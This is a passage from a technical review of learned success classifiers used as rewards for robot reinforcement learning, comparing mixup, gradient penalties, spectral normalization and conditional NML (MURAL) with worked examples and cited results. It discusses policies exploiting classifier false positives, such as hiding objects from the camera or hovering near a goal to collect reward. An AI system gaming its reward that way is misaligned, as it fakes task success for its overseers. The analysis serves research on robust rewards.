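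The reward was the classifier's logit, so in the one-dimensional example with mixup, a real success would receive a reward of 3.5 and the unfamiliar state at x = 5 would receive 17.5. Retraining was therefore probably the main protection in this system.

The hand learned both real-world tasks, one in about 5 hours and the other in about 17, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test what mixup contributed. Their ablations removed a network that compressed the camera images and a second policy that moved the objects to new positions. There were no resets, so without the second policy the main policy stayed near the goal during training and then failed from other starting positions. Two later robot systems, REBOOT and MEDAL++, combined mixup with other regularizers.

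### Scores beyond the blends

Every blend lies on a straight line between two training examples, so mixup does not directly limit scores elsewhere. In the one-dimensional example, all blends lie between −1 and 1, so the classifier's output at x = 5 does not affect the loss. Reducing the slope to 3.5 lowers the logit at x = 5, but that state still scores higher than any real success.

Mixup has a more serious gap when an input never varies in training, as in the example with a second number y that was always 0. Any blend of two such examples also has y = 0, so mixup doesn't teach the classifier how to respond to y. A detector with the logit 3x + 2y would still give a 99.9% score to the failure at x = −1 and y = 5. Similarly, blending ordinary views of a table doesn't teach a classifier how to score an image in which the robot has hidden every object from the camera.

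Networks trained with mixup can nevertheless be less confident on unfamiliar images. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of objects, then showed it unfamiliar kinds and random noise. They measured how often the network was more confident on a familiar image than on an unfamiliar one. Chance would give 50%.

| Method | Unfamiliar objects | Random noise |
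|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Dropout | 78.9% | 70.6% |

Dropout here means averaging several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Mixup did best in both tests, but it beat ordinary training by only 2.7 points on unfamiliar objects, which are more like what a robot's camera might record than noise is.

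Thulasidasan and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to images to move them away from the training data. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first and then quickly recovered, while the mixup network's confidence fell more gradually. This is encouraging, but the theorem by Hein and colleagues holds regardless of how a network was trained, so it also applies to networks trained with mixup. Random noise is also a weak test, because policy training searches for directions that raise the success score.

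### Too little confidence

Mixup's effect on calibration depends strongly on α. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Thulasidasan and colleagues measured a calibration error of 2.3% with ordinary training, 1.9% with α = 0.4 and 10% with α = 1. At α = 1, the network's accuracy exceeded its confidence. When they blended the images but gave each blend the label of the image with the larger weight, calibration didn't improve, so the improvement depended on the soft labels.

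Both robot systems used α = 1, the setting that made calibration worse on these photographs. Low confidence may do little harm if all scores fall together and the policy depends only on their order. But it matters with a fixed threshold such as the 88% rule, under which a real success whose score drops from 95% to 85% no longer earns a reward.

Adding an ensemble doesn't solve this. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that mixup and averaging an ensemble's predictions each reduce confidence, so together they can reduce it too much. They tested ordinary deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with a single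 network. The table gives calibration errors on CIFAR-10 and on versions of its images altered by blur, noise and other damage. The networks differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Classifier | Clean, without mixup | Clean, with mixup | Damaged, without mixup | Damaged, with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, Hu and colleagues | 3.3% | 14.0% | 17.6% | 12.4% |
| BatchEnsemble, Wen and colleagues | 1.8% | 6.4% | 12.9% | 9.3% |
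| Deep ensemble, Wen and colleagues | 0.8% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 8.0% |

In all three cases, mixup worsened calibration on familiar images and improved it on damaged ones. Networks tend to be overconfident on damaged images, so lowering confidence overall helps there. This tradeoff may suit a reward, since false positives usually do more harm than slightly low scores for real successes. On an artificial dataset with five clusters of points, Wen and colleagues found that the ensemble with mixup was confident only near the clusters. They considered this a fault, but a pessimistic reward should behave in much the same way.

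To remedy this, they used mixup only for classes on which the network's confidence exceeded its accuracy. This reduced BatchEnsemble's error to 1.2% on clean images and kept it at 9.7% on damaged ones. Hu and colleagues instead added a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input, which reduced their single network's errors to 7.5% and 7.3%.

*Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) also proposes a correction for the low confidence that mixup can cause. *CalibrateMix* (2025) instead aims to reduce overconfidence in wrong predictions by choosing which images to blend rather than pairing them at random. Adding this to an existing training method reduced calibration error on ImageNet from 9.4% to 8.5%, with almost no change in accuracy.

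*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that mixup can move a classifier away from correct probabilities even in a very simple case. In its example, a quarter of the labels are positive at input −1 and three quarters at input 1. Ordinary training reproduces these frequencies exactly, but mixup does not. The difference can be tiny. With a logit proportional to the input and α = 1, mixup lowers the prediction at 1 only from 75% to about 74.8%. None of these calibration studies involved a policy searching for high scores.

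### Faster learning and reward for near-successes

A disagreement penalty or a stricter threshold can slow learning by withholding reward. Singh and colleagues instead adopted mixup to make learning easier, and it helped greatly on two of their three simulated tasks. Reducing a classifier's extreme confidence can therefore also make its reward easier to learn from, although their experiment doesn't show that mixup reduced false positives.

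A smoother reward has a drawback, because it also rewards the policy for almost succeeding. Suppose a robot holding a book just outside its slot gets a score of 45%. If it tries to insert the book, it succeeds 30% of the time and scores 97%, but otherwise it drops the book and scores 10%. Trying scores 36% on average, so the policy does better by holding the book where it is. Trying only becomes worthwhile at a success rate of about 40%, and the policy can't improve at inserting the book if it never tries.

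With a sharp classifier that gives 1% to the held book, 100% to a success and 0% to a dropped book, trying to insert the book earns 30% on average, which is clearly better than holding it. The smooth reward is even more of a problem if the episode ends at the first success, because holding the book for 100 steps would then earn a total of 45, while inserting it immediately would earn about 1.

Retraining can weaken this incentive because the held position enters the training set as a failure, which should lower its score. Mixup partly counteracts this effect by giving intermediate labels to blends of that position with real successes. The incentive could explain why mixup slightly hurt mug pushing, but Singh and colleagues don't report where the mug ended up in those runs.

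## Limiting how steeply the score can change: gradient penalties and spectral normalization

Mixup makes a score change gradually between training examples, but only along the lines that join them. Two other methods limit how steeply the score can change in any direction. A gradient penalty adds to the training loss when the slope at sampled inputs departs from a target. Spectral normalization rescales the network's weights so that the slope can't exceed a fixed bound anywhere. Both come from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). Robot developers adopted them because a success classifier retrained against a policy plays much the same role as a GAN's discriminator.

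Both methods control the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a classifier's logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the logits of two inputs a distance of 2 apart differ by at most 2.

### Penalizing the slope at sampled inputs

For an input x, the gradient ∇D(x) lists how fast the output D changes as each input number changes. Its length, ‖∇D(x)‖, is the slope in the steepest direction. The usual penalty is

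λ · mean of (‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²,

where k is the target slope, usually 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty, often 10. The inputs x are typically random blends of a success and a state the policy has visited. Unlike mixup, the penalty needs no labels for these blends, because it only measures the slope there.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with successes at x = 1 and failures at x = −1, a penalty of weight 10 on the logit's slope keeps the logit from getting steeper than about 1.01x. A real success then scores 73% and a real failure 27%, but the unfamiliar state at x = 5 still scores 99.4%.

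The penalty does help in a case where mixup does not. In the example with a second number y that was always 0 in training, a detector with the logit 3x + 2y gave a score of 99.9% to a failure at x = −1 and y = 5. This detector's gradient has length √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, so the penalty applies to its slope in y even though y never varies in the data. Training removes that slope because it uses up part of the allowed steepness without helping to separate successes from failures. The failure's logit then falls from 7 to about −1, a score of 27%. A deep network is harder to control because it can be flat in y at the sampled inputs and steep farther away.

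Some versions of the penalty are one-sided and apply only when the slope exceeds k. Versions also differ in which slope they penalize. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) penalized the slope of the logit, while *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) penalized the slope of the probability. The probability is almost flat wherever the classifier is confident. If the logit is 30x for an input x, the probability's slope is 7.5 at x = 0 but only about 0.00001 at x = 0.5. Penalizing the probability's slope therefore discourages sharp boundaries but does little to stop the logit from rising beyond them.

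A target gradient norm of 1 is less strict when successes and failures are farther apart. If they were 20 apart in the one-dimensional example instead of 2, a logit with slope 1 would run from −10 to 10, and successes would score 99.995%. A two-sided penalty would even push a flatter classifier towards that confidence.

### Dividing each layer by its largest stretch

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The largest singular value of W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Spectral normalization divides W by this value, so the layer can no longer enlarge the difference between two inputs. ReLU units don't enlarge differences either, so the slope of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. Three layers with values of 2, 3 and 4 could produce a slope of up to 24, and normalizing them lowers that bound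 to 1.

Finding the largest singular value exactly is slow for big matrices, so engineers estimate it by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by W and rescale the result to length 1. Call it u.
3. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The length of Wv approaches the largest singular value.

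Each round enlarges the part of v that W stretches most, relative to the rest. Suppose v has two equal entries, and W multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1. The first three estimates are then 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Weights change little between training steps, so a program can keep v and run one round per step.

Spectral normalization bounds the slope at every input, including those far from the data, whereas a gradient penalty only influences the slope around the inputs where it is applied. But the network may be much flatter than the bound allows. Suppose a layer takes two numbers and multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 1, so the bound on the slope is also 1, but together the layers shrink every difference between inputs to a tenth.

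### How far the protection reaches

If a classifier gives a known failure a logit of −3 and the slope of its logit is at most 1, then the logit of any other state is at most −3 plus that state's distance from the failure.

| Distance from the known failure | Highest possible logit | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 7 | 99.9% |

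No state within 5 units of this failure can earn a reward under the 88% rule, but ten units away the limit allows almost any score. The limit therefore helps only near known failures, and states in which the robot has hidden an object or left the camera's view may be much farther away. The theorem by Hein and colleagues still applies to a ReLU network with limited slope, although the logit reaches an extreme value farther away.

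A slope limit should work better with a retrained classifier than with a frozen one. When VICE adds a false positive to the failures and training lowers its score, the limit also lowers the maximum score that nearby inputs can get, so the policy can't recover the reward by moving slightly. With a frozen classifier, the limit protects only inputs near the failures in the original data. Even with retraining, the policy may have to visit a great many false positives before every one it can reach is protected, since images can differ in thousands of directions.

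The same limit applies around successes. If a real success has a logit of 3 and the slope is at most 1, every state within half a unit of it has a logit of at least 2.5, which is a score of 92%. A plug that is almost inserted may be that close. For the classifier to give the success 88% and the near miss 12%, their logits must differ by 4, so the two states must be at least 4 units apart.

A limit on the slope over pixels is strictest for small, decisive details and most lenient for drastic changes of scene, which is roughly the opposite of what a defense against false positives needs. Suppose pushing a plug in the last half millimetre changes 30 pixels by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the images before and after is √(30 × 0.5²), or about 2.7. With a slope of 1, the best scores the classifier can give them, if symmetric around 50%, are about 20% and 80%. If moving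 the arm out of view changes 2,000 pixels by the same amount, the distance is about 22, which is far enough to allow any score. Measuring distance between learned features instead of pixels could reduce this mismatch, depending on what the features represent.

### Imitation with and without a slope limit

Blondé and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on slope limits, using adversarial imitation. In this method, a discriminator learns to tell an expert's states and actions from the policy's, and its score becomes the reward. This is close to VICE, but the score measures resemblance to the expert, not task success. The policy learned off-policy, from a stored mixture of its past experience. A critic network estimated the total future reward of each action, partly from its own estimates for later steps.

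They used six simulated environments, from a double pendulum with 11 state variables and one action to a humanoid with 376 state variables and 17 actions. The others were a hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". By default, they trained the discriminator on 10 expert demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step. They ran each experiment with five random seeds for 12 or 48 hours on 16 processes. They measured performance by the simulator's own reward, which the policy never received during training.

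Without a slope limit, the policies earned almost no true reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding softened expert labels, with values drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more but still left the policies far below the expert. With a gradient penalty, the policies came close to the expert's performance, and softening the labels added very little. The gradient penalty had a large benefit in every environment except the pendulum, the easiest one. Blondé and colleagues conclude that the penalty was necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance on their hardware.

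Spectral normalization's much worse result is surprising, since it should enforce the stricter limit. If every layer is normalized, the logit's slope is at most 1. The probability's slope is then at most 0.25, because the function that converts logits to probabilities is never steeper than that. This is already within the limit of 1 that the gradient penalty aims for. The gradient penalty probably didn't work by pulling slopes up towards 1, because the one-sided version, which can only push them down, gave similar results. More likely, either the normalization didn't achieve its nominal bound, or the penalty changed training in some way that the slope limit doesn't capture. In either case, the experiment is stronger evidence that the gradient penalty works than that a limited slope is all that matters.

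When the policy learned only from its current experience (on-policy), it reached top performance without any penalty. The hopper, walker and humanoid got there faster with the penalty, but the ant and the half cheetah got there faster without it. If the penalty's main effect were to remove false positives, on-policy learners should have needed it too, since they also maximize a discriminator's score. Its importance in the off-policy case fits the explanation by Blondé and colleagues, in which a discriminator that overfits the expert's data produces narrow peaks in the reward, the critic reproduces these peaks and spreads them through its own estimates, and the policy then optimizes toward them.

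Their critic already added noise to the actions it evaluated, to guard against such peaks by giving similar actions similar values. That smoothing was not enough without the gradient penalty on the reward.

Blondé and colleagues also tried two other ways of learning the reward. One of them, Xu and Denil's positive-unlabeled method, failed to produce an expert-like policy in any environment. In the hopper environment, its true reward stalled at about 1,000, compared with the expert's 4,112. This may not have been a fair test of the method, because Blondé and colleagues set the assumed fraction η to 0.25, and Xu and Denil had found that low values can make the classifier label everything a failure.

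The other alternative, random expert distillation, rewards the policy for familiar behavior and freezes the reward before the policy starts learning. Policies trained this way learned to stay upright and repeat the same mediocre movements until the episode ended, because the reward was nearly the same for any behavior that roughly resembled the expert's. This is the clearest case of exploitation in these experiments. Blondé and colleagues didn't combine this reward with a gradient penalty, so it is unclear whether one would have prevented the exploitation.

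### Where to apply the penalty

The penalty applies only at sampled inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. Blondé and colleagues compared three options, all with a target of 1 and a weight of 10: points on the lines between the policy's behavior and the expert's, points scattered around the expert's behavior, and points scattered around the policy's. Sampling on the lines gave the best results in every environment except the pendulum. The scattered versions also helped a great deal, but became unstable late in training for the walker and the half cheetah.

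They argue that a smooth reward along these lines guides the policy from its current behavior towards the expert's, like a curriculum. As the policy improves, the lines get shorter and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap between the two. The scattered points, by contrast, stayed just as spread out. The noise used to scatter them had a standard deviation of about 3.2, while the environments' observations only ranged from −5 to 5, so many of the points fell where the policy would never go.

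This design works well for guiding a policy but poorly for catching false positives. Points on the lines lie between the policy's current behavior and the expert's. When a policy first finds a way to hide the object, it leaves those lines, and the penalty samples the new states only after the policy has visited them.

### Satisfying the limit and performing well

To check whether the limit held in practice, Blondé and colleagues measured the discriminator's slope at the states and actions of the policies they were evaluating. They converted each slope into a score of

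exp(−max(0, slope − 1)²).

A slope of 1 or less scores 1, a slope of 2 scores 0.37, and a slope of 3 scores 0.02. With the penalty on the lines, the score stayed close to 1. With the penalty at scattered points, it settled between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the environment, and without a penalty it stayed near 0. When the penalty's weight was varied in powers of ten from 0.001 to 10, larger weights always gave a higher score, and a weight of 10 brought it to 1.

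Settings with higher scores also tended to earn more true reward. Blondé and colleagues call this a strong correlation, based on comparing the plotted curves rather than on a correlation coefficient. We also can't tell from the comparison whether the limited slope caused the better performance, because each setting of the penalty changed both. Spectral normalization is again an exception, since it should satisfy the limit but performed poorly.

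They then considered making the reward more pessimistic by multiplying it by this score. This would leave the reward unchanged where the discriminator's slope is within the limit and shrink it towards zero where the slope is too steep. Shrinking a negative reward raises it, so the method is pessimistic only when the reward is positive. But a well-chosen penalty already kept the score at 1 for these policies, so multiplying by it would have changed nothing. It would also miss false positives where the discriminator's output is nearly constant, such as a region where the probability is 99.9% throughout.

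### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

Blondé and colleagues also bounded the slope of the value function, which gives the total future reward that the critic tries to estimate. Let δ be the largest slope of the reward, A the largest slope of the environment's dynamics (how much a small change in the current state and action alters the next state), B the largest slope of the policy, and γ the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. For episodes without a time limit, they give the bound

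δ / √(1 − γ²C), with C = A² · max(1, B²).

Their proof assumes that the square of a sum is no larger than the sum of the squares, which is not true in general: (1 + 1)² is 4, while 1² + 1² is 2. Standard inequalities give a weaker bound,

δ / (1 − γA√(1 + B²)).

With A = 0.6, B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the published formula gives 1.24δ and the corrected one gives 6.25δ. Both are proportional to δ, so halving the steepness of the reward halves the bound on the value function. This proportionality supports limiting the reward's slope.

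Both formulas also require small differences between states to shrink quickly. A simulated robot's joints barely move in one time step, so a small displacement persists, and A is almost certainly above 1 in the tested environments. The formulas then give no bound. Episodes of fixed length still have one, but it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that steep dynamics or a steep policy can make the bound explode.

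The theory has another gap that matters more for false positives. It assumes a limit on the slope of the reward, but the penalty limits the slope of the probability. Their reward was −log(1 − D), where D is the probability that the behavior came from the expert. Its slope is the slope of D divided by 1 − D, so the reward is twice as steep as D when D is 50% and 100 times as steep when D is 99%. They argue that D rarely gets that high, because the discriminator should end up unable to tell the expert from a policy that imitates it well. That argument fails for a false positive with a score of 99%. Penalizing the slope of the logit avoids the problem, because neither log p nor −log(1 − p) is steeper than the logit.

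### Whether ordinary regularizers do as well

A year later, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 policies to compare design choices in adversarial imitation. According to the summary in a later version of Blondé and colleagues' paper, gradient penalties and spectral normalization were always among the best regularizers, but dropout (randomly switching off parts of the discriminator during training), weight decay and mixup often did about as well.

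Blondé and colleagues point out that these methods also tend to reduce the slope, though less directly. Weight decay, for instance, keeps the weights small, so each layer amplifies differences between inputs less. On this view, both studies show that the discriminator needs some form of regularization. But this weakens the original claim. If weight decay can match a gradient penalty, an explicit limit on the slope is not necessary, and the shared benefit could come from anything that keeps the discriminator from separating the two groups too easily.

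The studies' results also differ for spectral normalization, which was among the best methods in one and barely helped in the other. The larger study is probably the better guide to its typical effect because it covered many more combinations of settings. Neither study measured how often the discriminator gave high scores to bad behavior.

### Two robots that learned from images

Developers of real robots combined these methods with VICE. In one system, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023), in *REBOOT*, trained a four-fingered hand with 16 joints to turn objects into a desired pose. The objects were a three-pronged valve, a T-shaped pipe and a toy football. The classifier received 400 success images per task, and its loss was

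λ · L₁ + (1 − λ) · L₂ + 10 · (‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)².

The first two terms are equivalent to mixup. L₁ is the loss on the blended image with the first example's label, and L₂ is the loss on the same image with the second's. Weighting them by λ and 1 − λ gives the same result as blending the labels. The third term is a gradient penalty with a weight of 10 and a target slope of 1, the same settings that Blondé and colleagues used.

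Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues report that they found mixup and the gradient penalty essential for stabilizing VICE on tasks with images, and that both made the reward smoother and easier to learn from. This is useful testimony from people who built a working robot, but it is not a measured comparison. Their experiments were designed to answer other questions: whether the hand can learn on its own, and whether data from earlier tasks speeds up learning on the same object or a new one.

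In the main result, the hand learned about twice as fast when half of each training batch came from earlier tasks. On one pose of the three-pronged object, it reached 80% success either way, but took about half as long with the earlier data. The speed-up comes from the reused data, so it is not evidence for or against the gradient penalty. Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues also do not credit the regularizers with preventing exploitation. They note that a policy can fool a classifier trained in the ordinary way, and they use VICE to address this.

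Retraining did complicate the reuse of old data. The classifier for a new object would have given nearly all the old recordings a negligible reward, so the system kept the rewards that each earlier object's classifier had assigned.

*Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes MEDAL++, in which a robot arm practices both doing a task and undoing it, so that nobody has to reset the scene. The success images for its VICE classifier came from the final moments of human demonstrations. To regularize the classifier, they used spectral normalization and mixup, and randomly cropped and shifted the images by a few pixels.

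They did this because distinguishing success images from the policy's images is much easier than learning the task, especially early on. A classifier that separates the two perfectly gives almost no reward anywhere, so they made the classification harder. As with REBOOT, retraining was supposed to protect against exploitation.

On a simulated benchmark, the final performance of MEDAL++ was up to 30% better than that of competing methods. On four real tasks, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg, practice raised the success rate by 30 to 70% over imitating the demonstrations alone. These comparisons test the whole system, which also had several critics, extra sampling of demonstrations and a term that kept the policy close to the human's actions, so we can't tell from them how much spectral normalization contributed or whether it reduced false positives.

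*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) also reports that spectral normalization of the discriminator appeared to make training more stable and improve performance, while normalizing the value network made no noticeable difference. Weight decay also appeared to help in the real-robot experiment. The paper lists these among features that its developers either considered well known or had not rigorously tested for statistical significance.

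The reasons given for slope limits in this work are stable training and a reward that a policy can follow. Testing whether slope limits also help resist exploitation would require comparing the number of false positives with and without them. The test would also need to include a frozen classifier, because retraining could otherwise hide the effect.

### When the limit is too strong

A slope limit low enough to keep scores low in distant states also prevents the classifier from recognizing successes. Keeping the score at or below 27% at a distance of 10 from the failure with a logit of −3 requires a slope of at most 0.2. A real success 2 units away from that failure would then have a logit of at most −2.6, which is a score of about 7% at most.

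Blondé and colleagues found that too strong a limit hurts learning. When they set the target slope to 0, a choice with some theoretical support in research on generative networks, the policies learned poorly unless the penalty's weight was very small. The one-dimensional example shows why. With a target of 0 and a weight of 10 on the logit's slope, training settles at a slope of about 0.025, so a success scores 50.6% and a failure 49.4%. With a weight of 0.001, the slope is about 4.7 and a success scores 99%. Blondé and colleagues also found that a small weight made results worse when the target was 1, so the target and weight have to be chosen together.

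Spectral normalization can flatten the score even if no one sets a low target for its slope. If each of five layers preserves only 70% of the difference between successes and failures, the network's slope before the sigmoid is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. A success and a failure that lie 2 apart then score 54% and 46%.

In principle, a policy can learn from such a small difference, because a perfect optimizer needs only the order of outcomes. In practice, the policy may keep acting almost at random if it gains less reward from doing the task than from VICE's bonus for varied actions. The classifier's scores also shift when it is retrained, which can hide a gap of 8 percentage points. Under the 88% rule, neither outcome would earn any reward.

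A discriminator can be restrained too little as well as too much. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (Xu and Karamouzas, 2021) describes both extremes in training simulated characters to copy recorded movements. A discriminator that has learned too well gives a very low reward whatever progress the character makes, and learning stops. One that has learned too little can't detect the character's mistakes, so the character earns a good reward for an inaccurate imitation and has no incentive to improve.

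They combined a gradient penalty with two other measures. They averaged several discriminators that shared all their layers except the last, and they used a loss that drops to zero once a recorded movement scores above 1 or the character's movement scores below −1, so that training stops pushing scores further apart. The loss gives no incentive for confidence beyond those thresholds, and it does so without flattening the slope everywhere. But like Vecerik and colleagues' soft labels, it acts only on the training examples and does not constrain the scores of unfamiliar states.

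## Scoring unfamiliar states as undecided: the MURAL experiments

A slope limit strong enough to keep distant scores low also makes success and failure harder to distinguish. Conditional normalized maximum likelihood (NML) instead moves a score towards 50% only where the training data doesn't clearly determine the label. Li and colleagues used it in MURAL, mainly to make policies explore. An unfamiliar state scores below a success that is well represented in the training data, which helps against false positives. But it also scores above a known failure, so the policy gets some reward for going there.

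### Fitting each state both ways

To score a state s, conditional NML trains the classifier twice:

1. Add s to the training data as a success, fit the classifier, and record the probability a that it gives to success at s.
2. Add s as a failure instead, fit the classifier again, and record the probability b that it gives to failure at s.
3. The score is a/(a + b).

If s closely resembles known failures, the first fit can't give it a high probability of success without misclassifying those failures. So a is small, b is close to 1, and the score is near zero. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label easily, so a and b are both close to 1 and the score is close to 50%.

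The earlier detector gave a score of 99.9% to a failure at x = −1 and y = 5, although y was always 0 in training. Under NML, the first fit can classify this state as a success by giving y a large weight, which doesn't change its predictions on the training data. The second fit can classify it as a failure just as easily, so the score is 50%, and a real success at x = 1 scores higher than this failure.

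The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose an opponent reveals the label of s only after the classifier has assigned a probability q to each label. The regret is log a − log q(success) if the label is success, and log b − log q(failure) if it is failure. Dividing a and b by a + b makes both regrets equal to log(a + b), the smallest possible maximum. This regret also measures uncertainty, ranging from zero when only one label fits to log 2, or about 0.69, when both fit perfectly.

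The result depends on how flexible the classifier is. Suppose the logit must be a multiple of x, with 100 successes at x = 1 and 100 failures at x = −1. Labeling the unfamiliar state at x = 5 a failure lowers the best-fitting logit only to about 3.7x, which still gives that state an almost 100% probability of success, so NML does too. A network whose logit can rise or fall freely between x = 1 and x = 5 can fit either label, so NML gives 50%.

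Too much flexibility causes the opposite problem. Zhou and Levine (2020) warn in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* that a very expressive model can fit either label at almost any input, so NML gives scores of 50% even where the data should allow a confident answer. They recommend restricting the model, for example by penalizing large weights, and show that stronger penalties make its predictions less cautious.

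### What the score becomes when states are counted

Li and colleagues worked out the score exactly for the simplest case, in which the classifier keeps a separate probability for each state and learns nothing about one state from another. Suppose the success examples contain the state G times, and the policy has visited it N times. As in VICE, every visit counts as a failure. After adding one more success, the best-fitting probability of success is (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). After adding one more failure instead, the best-fitting probability of failure is (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Normalizing gives

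score = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from few observations. An ordinary classifier with a separate probability for each state would give G/(N + G).

| State | G | N | NML score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 50% | undefined |
| Visited 8 times, not among the successes | 0 | 8 | 1/10 = 10% | 0% |
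| Goal state, not yet visited | 10 | 0 | 11/12 = 92% | 100% |
| Same goal state after 90 visits | 10 | 90 | 11/102 = 11% | 10% |

A state outside the success examples scores 1/(N + 2) after N visits, so the score works like the count-based bonuses that researchers add to rewards to encourage exploration. The score starts at 50% and drops to 33% after one visit and 10% after eight.

The last row of the table shows the goal's score after a policy has begun to succeed. The 90 visits to the goal count as failures in the data and lower its score to about that of the state visited eight times without success. By the 11th visit, the goal already scores below 50%, so any state the policy has never seen scores higher. A policy that followed this reward closely would leave the goal soon after learning to reach it.

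MURAL largely avoids this because N counts only the visits in a sample of 2,048 states. Li and colleagues draw half of the sample from the success examples and half from stored visits. If all the success examples show the same goal state, its score in the formula can't fall below 50%, even if every stored visit is to that state.

However, the formula suggests that balancing can make MURAL partly forget a rarely visited false positive. Suppose a policy visited a failure state 100 times and the store now holds its maximum of 500,000 visits. About four in five samples of 1,024 visits would not include that state, so the formula would again give it 50%. A real network also learns from similar states, which should soften this effect.

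### Replacing two full fits with one gradient step

Fitting a network twice for every state is far too slow for reinforcement learning, so Li and colleagues replaced the full fits with meta-learning, the technique that Xie and colleagues used to learn a new goal from five images. Each meta-learning task is one of the fits that NML requires, using the current data plus one stored state labeled either success or failure. To score a state s, the program takes one gradient step from the meta-learned weights for each label, using the data plus s with that label. It then normalizes the two resulting probabilities as before.

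A single state s added to a large dataset has little influence on training. With 2,048 examples in batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain it. Li and colleagues therefore put s into every batch and reduced its weight to keep the total loss the same. They also gave nearby examples more weight than distant ones, using the factor exp(−2.3d/λ), where d is the distance from s. An example at distance λ counts a tenth as much as one at s.

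This weighting makes the score depend on the distance between states. That is reasonable when a state is a list of positions, but with camera images it would have the same weakness as a slope limit over pixels.

Computing a score this way takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 0.4 milliseconds for an ordinary classifier and 15 to 21 seconds for two full fits. The table shows how long one round of reinforcement learning takes, including collecting 1,000 new states. The times for full fits are extrapolations.

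| Task | Ordinary classifier | One gradient step per label | Two full fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 24 s | 39 s | 4.2 hours |
| Lifting a ball | 20 s | 41 s | 5.8 hours |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 37 s | 74 s | 4.8 hours |
| Robot hand | 48 s | 70 s | 4.9 hours |

MURAL therefore takes up to about twice as long per round as an ordinary classifier, which is a small drawback if it needs far fewer rounds. These networks were small and took at most a few dozen numbers as input.

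The approximation's inaccuracy seems to help. In a maze, further gradient steps bring the scores closer to the exact values of 1/(N + 2), which don't indicate the direction of the goal. After a single step, the scores still roughly follow the visit counts in visited areas, but they also rise towards the goal because the network generalizes from the success examples.

### Seven simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on two mazes with long corridors, three robot-arm tasks (pushing a puck, opening a door and lifting a ball), a four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze, and a robot hand with 16 joints that had to move an object across a table. They provided 150 success examples per task and repeated each run with five random seeds. They counted an attempt as successful if the simulator's own measurements showed that it ended close enough to the goal, so exploiting the classifier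 could not inflate the results. The door, for example, had to end within about 2 degrees of the target angle.

MURAL learned faster than VICE and usually reached a higher final success rate. It also matched or beat a hand-designed reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. VICE was a reasonably strong baseline, since Li and colleagues tuned it separately for each task and tried it with and without mixup and, on most tasks, with and without weight decay.

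In the maze experiments, VICE often led the policy to a place that was close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. MURAL's policy got past such places because repeated visits lowered their scores, while unvisited parts of the corridor still scored 50%. By the end of training it had visited about 70% of the state space, much more than VICE. It skipped the remaining 30%, which suggests that the success examples guided its search.

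Li and colleagues also compared MURAL with VICE plus an exploration bonus, which tests whether any such bonus would do as well. For the arm tasks, they used a bonus based on random network distillation, which rewards the kind of prediction error that Yu and colleagues subtracted. In the mazes, they used exact visit counts, which a real robot would not have. MURAL did better than both combinations and than two methods that explore without using success examples.

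Several ablations help to explain why:

- Taking one gradient step per label without meta-learning the starting weights made performance much worse, so the preparation matters.
- In another test, the NML classifier learned only from visited states, and its score was added to an ordinary classifier's reward. This also did poorly. NML works better when a single classifier handles both novelty and resemblance to success.
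- Li and colleagues divided a maze into a 16 × 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that nearby numbers no longer meant nearby places. MURAL still solved it in most runs and VICE did not, but MURAL did better in the original maze, where it could generalize.

Another MURAL experiment used a maze with success examples at one end and hidden rewards at the other. VICE went only towards the examples. MURAL searched both ends, found the hidden rewards and settled there because they were easier to reach. This helps when the extra rewards are real, but the same search would also find any false positives.

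These experiments are good evidence that NML speeds up exploration, but they provide much less evidence about exploitation. Li and colleagues didn't count how often the policy reached failure states that the classifier scored highly. The classifier also received exact positions instead of images, so the robot could not trigger a false success by hiding the ball from a camera.

### A bonus where other methods subtract a penalty

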